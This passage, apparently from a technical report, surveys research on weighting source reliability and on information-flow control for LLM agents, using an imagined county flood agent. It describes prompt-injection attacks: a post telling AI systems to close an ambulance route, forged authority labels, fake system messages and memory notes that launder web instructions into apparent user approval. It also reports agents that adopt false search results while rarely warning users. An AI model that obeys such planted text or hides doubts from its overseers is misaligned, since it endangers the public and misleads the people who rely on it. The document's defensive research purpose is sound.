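Page text mostly made the judgements worse, perhaps because it led the models to weigh style, but it helped when two domains had nearly the same PageRank. When Qwen3-32B scored such pairs together, it got 36% right from the domain names alone, which is worse than guessing, and 75% with the text. On the Wikipedia measure, the same method matched the order of films well (0.90) but the order of songs poorly (0.52).

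Yao and colleagues then had the models filter documents for 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages, chosen to include both high and low PageRank. Without a filter, the five models averaged 55.0% accuracy. Their average was 50.3% when they kept the three pages they judged most relevant, 57.8% with the three most useful and 69.7% with the three most authoritative. They judged authority from the web addresses alone.

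The test conditions favoured the filter, because the researchers picked subjects on which obscure pages often mislead. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), rating documents first raised a model's score on a truthfulness test only slightly, from 85.03 to 85.19. Prominence is also a poor guide to the reliability of many of the flood agent's feeds. Yao and colleagues note that some official websites have low PageRank because few pages link to them. No page links to the bridge gauge.

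### Calculating weights outside the model

Developers can instead have software weight the documents. The simplest method is to fix a number for each type of source in advance. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ranked documents by:

score = similarity to the question × source prior

The prior was 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for organisations' reports, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The score is the prior times the similarity, so a user's post about the bridge with a similarity of 0.85 would score 0.34, and a terse police entry with a similarity of 0.60 would score 0.54.

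They tried this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But the share of misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two of the ten questions. With so few questions, these figures are only a rough indication. The priors also rate an unknown source below an ordinary user's post. The Admiralty Code's F grade is meant to prevent this confusion between "unknown" and "bad".

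Software can also learn the weights from experience. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, gave every source the same starting score. After each answer that drew on the retrieved documents, the system estimated how much each document had contributed. It added that amount to the source's score if the answer was correct and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. It ranked new documents by:

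(1 − α) × relevance + α × reliability

Here α sets how much the record counts, and the system rescales reliability so that the most reliable source scores 1 and the least reliable scores 0. It stores the scores on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so that no single party can alter them unnoticed.

The researchers simulated six sources by replacing between 0% and 100% of the correct wording with random words. When all six sources covered the same documents, a small Llama model using the scores answered 42.7% of questions correctly after 500 warm-up questions, compared with 30.6% without the scores and 44.2% with entirely clean sources. When each source held different documents, the scores raised accuracy only from 28.7% to 30.6%, because the most reliable source often didn't have the relevant document. The flood agent's feeds are more like the second case, since the police log contains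 nothing about the water level.

The score is also a running total, which rewards frequent use. If every contribution counts as 1, a source that is right 60 times and wrong 40 times gains 20 points, while one that is right nine times and wrong once gains 8. Dividing by the number of reports would fix this. A harder problem is that someone has to tell the system which answers were correct, and during a flood that information may arrive days later.

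*CrEst*, by Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), needs no feedback because it infers credibility from agreement. It converts each document to a vector and assumes that an unseen true document lies close to most of the others. For documents i, j and k, with squared distances δ between them, the estimated squared distance of i from the truth is:

½ × (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

A source's credibility is 1 divided by its estimated distance from the truth. Suppose a police log and a camera caption are 2 apart, and a hoax post is 6 from each. The log and the caption are then each an estimated 1 from the truth, which gives them a credibility of 1, while the post is an estimated 5 from it, which gives it a credibility of 0.2. If the caption is replaced by a second hoax post that is 2 from the first and 6 from the log, each post gets a credibility of 1 and the log gets 0.2. If the two posts are exact copies,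 the distance between them is 0, so their estimated distance from the truth is also 0 and their credibility is unlimited.

With Mistral-7B, the method raised accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points on four sets of short-answer questions. Results with Gemma-7B ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of about 31. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when most documents are unreliable. Vectors of this kind also tend to reflect a text's subject, so "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed" could be close together even though they contradict each other.

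### Whether models obey a reliability label

In those tests, *CrEst* passed its estimates to the model by writing low, medium or high credibility in the prompt. This works only if the model acts on such labels. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by replacing the correct answer in agents' search results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.

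Across 14 models, the agent's final reply included the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was still 56.4% on questions the models could answer correctly without searching. The researchers then added reliability labels to the altered results for six of the models and told those models to take the labels into account.

| Label on the altered results | Wrong answer adopted |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% |
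| "High" | 74.9% |
| "Low" | 70.3% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |

All six models adopted the wrong answer less often when its source was labeled "Low" than when it was labeled "High", so the labels had some effect, but the average difference was less than five percentage points. Naming the source mattered even less. The models adopted the wrong answer 72.2% of the time when it was attributed to Reuters and 72.0% when it was attributed to Reddit. The agents probably had no accurate search result to use instead, so the test shows how much a label makes a model doubt a source, not how the model chooses between two sources.

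The models often noticed a problem but carried on. When a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong search answer, it mentioned a conflict in its reasoning 59.3% of the time. Yet across the search and calculation tests, the models warned the user in only 4.2% of the replies in which they adopted false content. Telling the six models to check conflicting results with further searches reduced adoption of false content from 75.4% to 70.0% without reducing accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare the results with their own knowledge reduced adoption to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

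*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a label should change an answer. Small models answered four-option questions with a hint from a source whose accuracy the prompt stated. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 3r/(1 − r). A source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, so its hint should change nothing, and a hint from a less accurate source should count against the answer it suggests.

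Two language models with only about 2 billion parameters each moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source an accuracy of 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4 for one model and 1.5 for the other. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still made the models favour the suggested answer, on average by enough to raise a 25% chance to about 34%. The models did move away from an answer when a professor stated that it was wrong, so they could use explicit negative evidence. Larger models may follow stated accuracies better.

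### When a document claims authority for itself

*Whose Facts Win?* used only invented government agencies, yet a plausible name above a table was enough to change the models' answers. An attacker can make up such a name just as easily. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) raises a similar concern about models that read images. These models associate news brands with different levels of credibility, which an attacker could exploit to make false content look trustworthy.

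Calculated weights have the same weakness if the software takes the source's type from the document. A false government label in a misleading AI-generated page would raise the page's prior from 0.30 to 0.90, tripling its score. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that misleading documents with false source labels were harder to suppress. The software therefore has to take the type from its own provenance record, not from the document's text.

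### Training models to rank the parties they obey

AI developers have put more effort into the related problem of whose instructions a model should follow. Under an instruction hierarchy, the model's provider outranks the application's developer, who outranks the user, and tool output comes last. The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can still satisfy every higher-ranked one.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind, such as a system message that forbids a word and a user who tries to get the model to write it. A second model generated new attacks throughout training, and a short program checked each response. The tasks were deliberately easy, so that a failure would show that the model had trouble following the hierarchy rather than doing the task.

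Training raised the model's average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human testers, who could keep refining their attacks, succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check on the output lowered the 11.7% to 7.1%. The training also made the model more resistant to messages containing a fake system message, which claims authority for its instructions as a document might claim authority for its contents. Evaluators preferred the trained model's ordinary chat replies slightly less often.

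The usual hierarchy has only a few levels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tested whether models could follow explicit priority tags with up to 12 levels. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. One mistake among several instructions failed the whole task. The results also depended on details that shouldn't matter. Changing the tags from ranks to scores lowered the results of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tasks by about eight percentage points each. Shifting the priority scores by up to three points, without changing their order, changed the outcome of at least 8% of tasks for five of six models. Developers have since released newer models, so the percentages may be out of date.

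An instruction hierarchy determines which sources a model takes instructions from, but not which sources it relies on for facts. A model trained perfectly on the hierarchy would ignore a comment telling it to list the bridge as open, but it could still accept a comment claiming that the bridge had reopened. Whether a text counts as an instruction or as information also depends on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives an example in which the same email is harmless information in one conversation and amounts to a forbidden request in another.

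### Dividing the work between the model and the software

A model can use context that a table of priors leaves out. If the table assigns "government" a prior of 0.90, for example, the police log gets the same weight on the water level as on closures. A model can also notice that a claim makes no sense. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted only 12.6% of altered answers that had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, compared with 68.0% of plausible ones. When a first-time caller describes exactly where a crack runs under the bridge, a model can assess the description, while the software can use only the caller's record, which is empty.

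Calculated weights are more consistent than the models' own judgments. Repeating a table or changing the format of a tag altered the models' answers, but neither would alter a stored count of how often the police log has been right. Persuasive text wouldn't change the count either, whereas the models in Korn's tests often rejected correct passages once a planted document had described them as outdated. An inspector can also recalculate the count after a mistake.

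The evidence favours having the model do the work that depends on reading, which is extracting the claims and judging how well each one fits the other reports. Software can keep the sources' records, combine the claims and give the model the result to put into words. Where the model has to read the documents itself, removing an unreliable one will probably work better than labelling it. The authority filter raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and a "Low" label changed adoption by about 5, though the two tests are too different to compare directly. The software can still list the removed reports for the duty officer.

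The software can also limit how much the model's assessment of a report changes the result. Suppose the assessment can multiply or divide the odds that the report is right by at most 3. The police log is right 99% of the time, so its odds are 99 to 1. A comment that makes the model rate the log as unreliable could lower them only to 33 to 1, or 97%. The same limit would prevent the model's assessment alone from ruling out the jammed gauge, because it would lower odds of 299 to 1 only to about 100 to 1. The readings that contradict the gauge therefore have to enter the calculation as separate evidence, with weights that the model doesn't control.

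## Keeping untrusted inputs from steering actions

Limiting how much the model can change a probability doesn't stop a social post from steering its actions. Suppose the county lets the flood agent issue road-closure orders, and a post contains an instruction for AI systems to close Station Road, the ambulances' main route to the hospital. The agent could assess the river and the bridge correctly and still request the closure.

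Filters miss some injected instructions, and about one in 200 attempts succeeded against even the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition. With information-flow control, software outside the model records which sources could have influenced each piece of data. It refuses certain actions based on that record rather than the text's content, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

### Labels that can only get worse

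Dorothy Denning published the standard model for tracking information flow in 1976. Every piece of data has a label, the labels are ordered, and a rule determines the label of anything made from several pieces. For example, a report that draws on a public file and a secret file is labeled secret. Integrity labels record who could have influenced the data, and an output similarly takes the label of its least trusted input.

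*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to label data. The simpler one uses only the labels "trusted" and "untrusted". The other lists everyone who could have written to the data, and combining two pieces of data joins their lists. A summary of the police log and the local news page would then have the label "police staff, journalists, any reader". Including "any reader" means that a reader could have influenced the summary, whether or not one did.

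The rule is cautious because software usually can't determine which inputs a model used. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, also follows this rule, so an output can get the label of an input that had no effect on it.

The labels matter when the agent tries to do something consequential. In the simplest policy, the software allows such an action only if everything that could have influenced it is trusted. Here is what happens to the post about Station Road:

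1. The software fetches the post and labels it untrusted, because anyone can write one.
2. The model reads the post in the same conversation as the duty officer's request for updates. The request is trusted, but the conversation is now untrusted.
3. The model obeys the post and requests a closure order for Station Road. The request comes from an untrusted conversation, so it is untrusted too.
4. Before running the tool, the software checks its policy, which requires a trusted request for any closure. It refuses the order and logs the attempt.

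The attacker has fooled the model, but the road stays open. Rewording the post wouldn't help, because the check doesn't use the post's text. Passing the post through another model first wouldn't help either. In *SPA* (2026), a system of this kind, an isolated model's output inherits the combined label of everything that model read, so an attacker can't make hostile text look trusted by having it summarized.

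But the software would also refuse the order if the post were honest and Station Road really were under water.

### FIDES: hiding data from the planner

In the simplest design, an agent that reads one post can't close any road for the rest of the conversation. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES that avoids some of these restrictions by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

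Suppose the duty officer asks the agent to summarise the latest posts about Mill Lane and send the summary to the road crew. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. It labels each field of the search result separately. The time of a post, which the platform records, may be trusted even though the text isn't.
2. It compares each label with the conversation's. If showing a field to the planner would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
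3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents of that variable. The summary goes into a new variable, also untrusted.
4. The planner requests a message to the road crew with the new variable as its text.
5. FIDES checks the request. The tool and the recipient came from a trusted conversation, and the policy allows untrusted text in the message, so FIDES sends it.

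A hostile post can't redirect the message, but it can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the second model to write an empty summary.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on a piece of information, such as whether any post mentions a trapped person. It can query the second model for a yes-or-no answer and read only that. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a "yes" from untrusted text while rejecting a paragraph. If the planner reads the full text instead, the conversation becomes untrusted and the usual restrictions apply.

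Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in four environments (an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack). The completion rates below are averages over the four environments.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
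| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Hiding the data prevented most attacks, and the checks stopped the rest. FIDES also recovered some work that the checks would otherwise have blocked. Its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

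The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels in this test matched the attacks unusually well. A county labelling its own feeds wouldn't know which fields attackers would use.

### CaMeL: writing the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains that one model writes a program for the task without reading any untrusted data. A second model reads that data and returns values but can't use tools. As the program runs, CaMeL labels the values and checks its policies before sensitive actions.

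For the flood agent, the program might go through the county's list of roads, use the second model to check whether any posts report flooding on each one, and send the results to the duty officer. A post can change an entry in the results, but it can't add a step, because the program was complete before the agent read the post.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 AgentDojo banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They used nine attacks and three repetitions, but some of the attacked runs didn't finish.

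| CaMeL | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy checks off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Policy checks off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| Policy checks on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Policy checks on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the plan from the data stopped over 99% of the attacks without any checks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack was easy to stop this way because it needed an action that no sensible plan for the task would include. Adding the checks stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

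A fixed plan suits work whose steps are known in advance. During a flood, the steps often aren't known, because a call about a trapped family should change what the agent does next.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can label a value as more trusted than it should be. Suppose a program starts with "warning = on" and switches the warning off if a post says the water has fallen. If no post says so, the warning stays on and keeps its trusted label, even though the posts determined the result. CaMeL misses this because it updates a label only when the program changes the value. Garby and colleagues wrote a programming language that tracks such cases. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that, in this language, untrusted data can't alter a trusted result unless the program explicitly allows it. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker could affect by preventing the program from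 finishing.

### Why fusion spreads the worst label

An agent that reads one web page can keep most of its work trusted. But the flood agent reads emergency calls, posts and a news page with open comments every fifteen minutes, so any report based on all twelve feeds is untrusted from the first round. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, because labels that cover every source no longer distinguish anything. The conversation also doesn't regain trust by itself. In *APPA* (2026), another control system for agents, each new input can only keep or tighten the restrictions on a run.

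The rule can also lower a claim's trust label when the evidence for the claim gets stronger. If only the police log records a closure, the claim is trusted. If three callers who have each seen the barrier then confirm it, the claim is more probable but its label changes to untrusted, and further confirmation can never improve the label.

Under the simplest policy, any post the model reads, even one about the weather, would block a closure order based on the police log. An attacker could use this to keep a dangerous road open. Refusing to act is a safe default for a bank transfer, but it may not be safe when a road is flooding.

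Developers can slow the spread of restrictive labels by choosing how their agents are connected. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents without language models and measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a restrictive label or ran under one. In one test, five agents carried out tasks of 20 calls, four of which introduced such a label. Routing everything through a central coordinator raised the affected share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication, because the coordinator picked up every label it passed on.

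Having only a few agents make the calls that introduced labels also helped. Adding agents helped too, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement completely stopped the labels from spreading. The simulated labels marked sensitive data rather than untrusted data, but both kinds of label combine in the same way. The county could therefore give the public feeds to a separate agent and keep their text away from the agent that issues orders.

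### Evidence without authority

Part of the conflict disappears if the agent judges how likely a claim is to be true separately from what the claim's sources may direct it to do. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for cases where something that should only be evidence gains the power to choose or authorise an action. For example, an error log may correctly identify the file that caused a fault, but it shouldn't be able to mark a change to that file as approved.

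In an earlier example, three independent callers raised the probability of a closure from 10% to 91%. The agent can use that figure in its report to the duty officer even though every caller was a stranger. A hundred more callers might raise it almost to 100%, but they still wouldn't have the power to close a road. For a closure order, the division could look like this:

| Part of the order | What public reports may affect | Who decides |
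| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of action | Nothing | The county, in its written rules |
| Road | Which roads on the county's list the agent proposes | The duty officer |
| Stated reason | Quoted text, with its source | The agent |
| Approval | Nothing | The duty officer |

This doesn't fully solve the problem, because evidence is meant to influence decisions. Suppose the county wants the agent to switch on a flood-warning sign whenever the probability of flooding there exceeds 90%. That probability depends on reports from untrusted callers, so a strict check would stop the agent from switching on the sign. The county has to make an exception for the probability but not for the callers' words. Callers can then affect whether that sign lights up, but not what it displays or what else the agent does. How easily a hoaxer could push the probability past 90% depends on how the agent weights its sources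 and detects copied reports.

### More precise labels

One refinement is to label each argument of an action (each value the agent passes to a tool) instead of the action as a whole. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a monitor that sorts arguments by what they do. PACT lets a web page supply the body of an email, which is content, but not the recipient, which determines where the agent sends it. When a value combines several parts, PACT gives it the lowest trust level among them and keeps the full list of their sources.

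With the three strongest of five models, PACT stopped every attack on AgentDojo and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as judging whole actions, but Costa and colleagues describe a policy that checks a message's recipient and not its text, so PACT and FIDES may be more similar than the comparison suggests.

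PACT handled every case correctly in smaller tests that supplied perfect labels. When software generated the labels for 20 real tools, it identified an argument's role correctly 87.1% of the time and its provenance 77.4% of the time. The flood agent has only a dozen feeds and a few tools, so the county could write its labels by hand.

Another refinement is to base an output's label only on the inputs that influenced it. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages affected a model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the model still reports a closure after reading only the police log and the camera caption, the new answer doesn't need the posts' label. The second run matters because tests of influence are unreliable, as the earlier citation experiments showed.

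*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes labels that measure how much information an output contains about each source, but this is still a research direction. The types in FIDES give a rough measure, since a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit and a choice from a list of 12 roads contains at most about 3.6. Such answers are too small to hold an instruction. The number of bits doesn't measure possible harm, though, because a wrong yes-or-no answer about whether the bridge is open could still be dangerous.

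### Endorsement by a person or a quorum

A system that never raises a label will eventually block something the county needs to do. Endorsement raises a label deliberately and according to rules. Garby and colleagues let their agent write endorsements into its program before the agent read any untrusted data. Removing this ability reduced the share of banking tasks it completed from 75% to 62.5% with one model, and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. Each figure comes from only 48 runs, but some of the tasks were impossible without an endorsement.

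An endorsement should be narrow. In PACT, a certificate specifies the requirement it waives and the kind of argument it covers, and the value keeps its original list of sources. If the duty officer phones the police and confirms that Mill Lane is flooded, the officer should endorse that claim for a closure order there. Endorsing the whole conversation would give every post in it the same power.

People who approve actions also make mistakes. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests cause fatigue, so an officer who sees forty in an hour may stop reading them. Even so, a valid digital signature is no substitute for the officer's judgement.

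Software can enforce the requirement for approval. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this with types, the categories that a programming language assigns to values. In the paper's example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from a particular database. The writing function accepts only values of the type "Trusted", and only the function that reads the database can create them. The agent can sort and filter entries, but if its program tries to write an invented entry, the software rejects the program before it runs. Similarly, the closure tool could accept only an "approved closure", which only the officer's approval screen can create.

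The county could also let a quorum of feeds endorse a claim. If it assumes that an attacker controls at most one of its restricted feeds, such as the police log, the camera and the gauges, agreement between two of them guarantees that at least one uncompromised feed supports the claim. If the attacker could control two, the county would need three feeds to agree. Agreement then raises the claim's trust label as well as its probability, and an attacker can't cancel the endorsement by adding a post.

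Requiring a quorum of feeds to agree works only if the model extracts claims from each feed separately and the feeds are independent. The claim that the bridge had reopened would count once at most, and not at all if the county excludes feeds that anyone can write to. A quorum can also be wrong without any tampering, as when two gauges share a faulty data logger.

### Tracking influence through paraphrase

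FIDES and CaMeL label data by where it could have gone. After an incident, the county would want to know whether, for example, a hoax post actually led to a particular closure. Searching the closure order for the post's words may fail because a model can paraphrase them, or because the post changed the agent's decision without leaving any text in the order.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. It builds a graph of how content moved between sources, tools and memory, then looks for signs of each source in each sensitive action. The first tests take little computation. NeuroTaint adds a random code to some sources and checks whether the code reappears, then looks for shared sequences of text. It then converts the text to vectors to compare meanings, both for whole documents and for smaller pieces.

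If none of these tests finds a link, NeuroTaint checks whether the source changed the decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have taken the action. This prediction is weaker evidence than repeating the whole run would provide.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content influenced a sensitive action.

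| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were correct) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall (share of real influences found) | 93.5% | 54.0% |

NeuroTaint found 75 of the 85 cases that depended mainly on recognising reworded text, and 37 of the 40 that depended on the test with neutral text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block possible data flows rather than determine whether one occurred. The systems performed almost identically on two existing benchmarks for unsafe actions.

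The agents in the main test ran on GPT-4.1-mini. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues think this is partly because the stronger model refused some of the attacks, so there was no influence to detect in those cases.

Most of the false alarms involved an action on the same topic as the source, or one based on the model's prior knowledge. That is a concern when combining feeds, since all twelve may describe the same bridge. A closure based entirely on the police log would resemble every post about the closure. The audit adds only about a quarter of a second per unit of the agent's work, but it runs after the action and so can't block it. The county could use it to find which later reports and orders to recheck after exposing a hoax.

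### What a correct check still lets through

Garby and colleagues' agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successes came from the same attack on the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced with a false payment request. The agent had endorsed the file's contents because the task depended on them. Without that endorsement, the system would have blocked both the attack and payment of a genuine bill. CaMeL's developers exclude this attack from the threats their system is meant to stop.

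Kim and colleagues list related cases, such as false values for financial settings and malicious software packages. The problem can also occur without an attacker. Suppose the county allows the agent to reopen a riverside road when the bridge gauge reads less than 3 metres. The gauge has jammed at 2.9 metres, but the water is really at 4.2 metres. The gauge and the rule are both correctly labelled as trusted, so the check passes and the agent sends traffic into the water.

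An action of this kind needs one test of whether the sources have the authority to trigger it and another of whether the claim is probable enough. The 15:00 gauge reading was labeled with a 4% chance of being correct, so a rule that also required a 95% chance would have kept the road closed. The second test is only as reliable as the agent's method of combining sources, which information-flow control can't improve.

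Another gap is the text that people read. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, although they note that developers can check those too. For the flood agent, a reply to the duty officer may be the most consequential output, because the officer has full authority to reopen the bridge and might do so after reading a summary that omits the police entry. *SPA* checks each item before displaying it and withholds those that fail. The flood agent can't hide every public report from the officer, but its software can copy the police entry directly from the log and place it beside the summary.

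## How trust labels are lost in summaries, memory and messages between agents

Information-flow control works only while data keeps its label. Within one task, software can label every value and update the labels at each step. But the flood agent also summarizes long sessions, writes notes for later rounds and reads another agency's digest. In each case a language model rewrites the text, and the new version has no label unless software carries the label over separately.

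### How a web page becomes a permission

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, describe how a suggestion from an outside source can turn into an apparent permission:

1. While working on a task, an agent reads a web page that tells it to resume "workflow PM-A011" whenever it sets up a monitor.
2. A model condenses the session into a note: "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup".
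3. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the note for a new task. Nothing in it mentions the web page, and it reads like something the user set up.
4. The agent runs the workflow because the user appears to have approved it.

They call this provenance laundering because the suggested action remains but its low-trust source is no longer recorded. When they ran a similar case on a local test server, the agent posted a product review the user had not requested.

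During the flood, a web page might claim that county agents reopen Mill Lane once the bridge gauge reads below 3 metres. If the agent saves this as "County procedure: reopen Mill Lane below 3 metres", it may later follow the note as if the county had written it.

Xu and colleagues had six open models with up to 14 billion parameters write memories of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. Xu and colleagues prompted the models for helpful notes without mentioning sources, so a better prompt might lower these rates. With one model, 99% of the memories obscured the source, but only 8.3% of the attacks led to a harmful action in the next task. Counting only successful attacks would therefore have missed most of the mislabelled memories.

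Labels also disappear without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) started with claims of authorisation that were marked as unverified. Five summarisers lost that label in about 10% to 13% of cases, and models that compressed text for memory lost it in 36% to 90%. For example, a note that a caller "says the police have approved reopening, unverified" could become "police have approved reopening". In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had.

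An agent can still lose track of its sources with the memory feature turned off. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session has to be condensed, and that the summary loses the sources in the same way.

### Three channels for laundering

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies three channels through which untrusted content can gain authority.

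An untrusted claim can come to look trusted in three ways. The agent's own summary can drop the label, as in the example above. A trusted tool can also repeat the claim. If the county's road database has a field for public comments, a resident's "bridge open" can come back as the output of an official database. The third way is manufactured corroboration, where an attacker plants the same claim in several places so that a rule requiring agreement accepts it.

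Louck tested defences against attacks through these channels with eight models from six companies. The attacks were meant to make an agent take a consequential action, such as a payment, because of something in its memory.

| Defence | Success of direct attacks | Success of laundered attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing what each note derives from | 0% | 47% |
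| Information-flow control, with memory treated as clean | 84% | 68% |
| Authority fixed by origin | 0% | 0% |

Tracing failed when a paraphrase broke the link to the original page, because the software then trusted the note instead. In a smaller test, a stricter rule that refused every action whose origin was unclear cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked legitimate actions. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, because the records correctly showed that a trusted tool had supplied the value.

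### Fixing authority on arrival

Louck's own system, TMA-NM, never infers authority from what a text contains. It works as follows:

1. When an item enters memory, software records its origin from the channel it arrived on. Outside content can't trigger a consequential action, the agent's own notes can inform it but not trigger one, and content from the user or a trusted tool can do both.
2. Anything the agent derives from an item takes the lowest authority among its inputs. A trusted tool's output is trusted only if everything that went into the call was trusted too.
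3. If an action depends on an untrusted value, two independent trusted sources must confirm that value, or the user must authorise the action. The authorisation works once and covers only that tool and value.
4. Software logs each decision in a chain of hashes, so that nobody can alter an earlier entry unnoticed.

If a post reports that Station Road is flooded, the agent's summary of the post still counts as outside content. The agent can close the road only if, for example, the police log and the camera both show the flooding, or the duty officer approves the closure.

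Removing the first step returned attacks to their undefended success rate. Removing the option of confirmation by other sources let no attacks through, but it cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%. The labels also survived when Louck used Mem0, a memory system that rewrites notes as it stores them. Attacks on that system succeeded 50% of the time without the defence and never with it.

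The two confirming sources have to be independent, as with any quorum. When an attacker controlled two sources that shared an upstream provider, attacks succeeded 67% of the time if the software counted the sources as separate, and never if it counted them as one.

Like FIDES by default, TMA-NM restricts actions but lets untrusted notes influence replies, provided that the agent shows where they came from.

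### Matching authority to risk

Xu and colleagues propose a memory firewall, PPMF, that requires more authority for riskier actions. It ranks sources from lowest to highest authority as unknown, outside content, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

| Type of action | Minimum authority | Flood example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading or searching | Outside content | Looking up a road that a post mentions |
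| Opening a saved workflow or account | User history | Opening the officer's usual map |
| Changing something outside the agent, paying, or changing a password | User confirmation | Closing a road |

Before an action, the software identifies which memories support each argument, such as the name of the road. It uses stored identifiers where it can. If several memories match, it applies the lowest authority, so the officer's confirmation for Mill Lane can't authorise the closure of Station Road. Writing "user-confirmed" in a note has no effect, because the software reads only its own records.

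On the test server, an undefended agent carried out all 20 harmful actions. A filter that checked the notes' content let six harmful actions through and blocked all five harmless tasks. PPMF blocked all 20 harmful actions and allowed all five harmless tasks. However, every harmless task had a recorded confirmation and no harmful action did, so this result mainly shows that the software applied its rule correctly.

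In one set of tests, Xu and colleagues put readable source information in the notes but removed the check before actions. Attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary notes, so a label that only the model reads may offer no protection. Inferring the source from a note's wording didn't work either. A strict version blocked every harmless task, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

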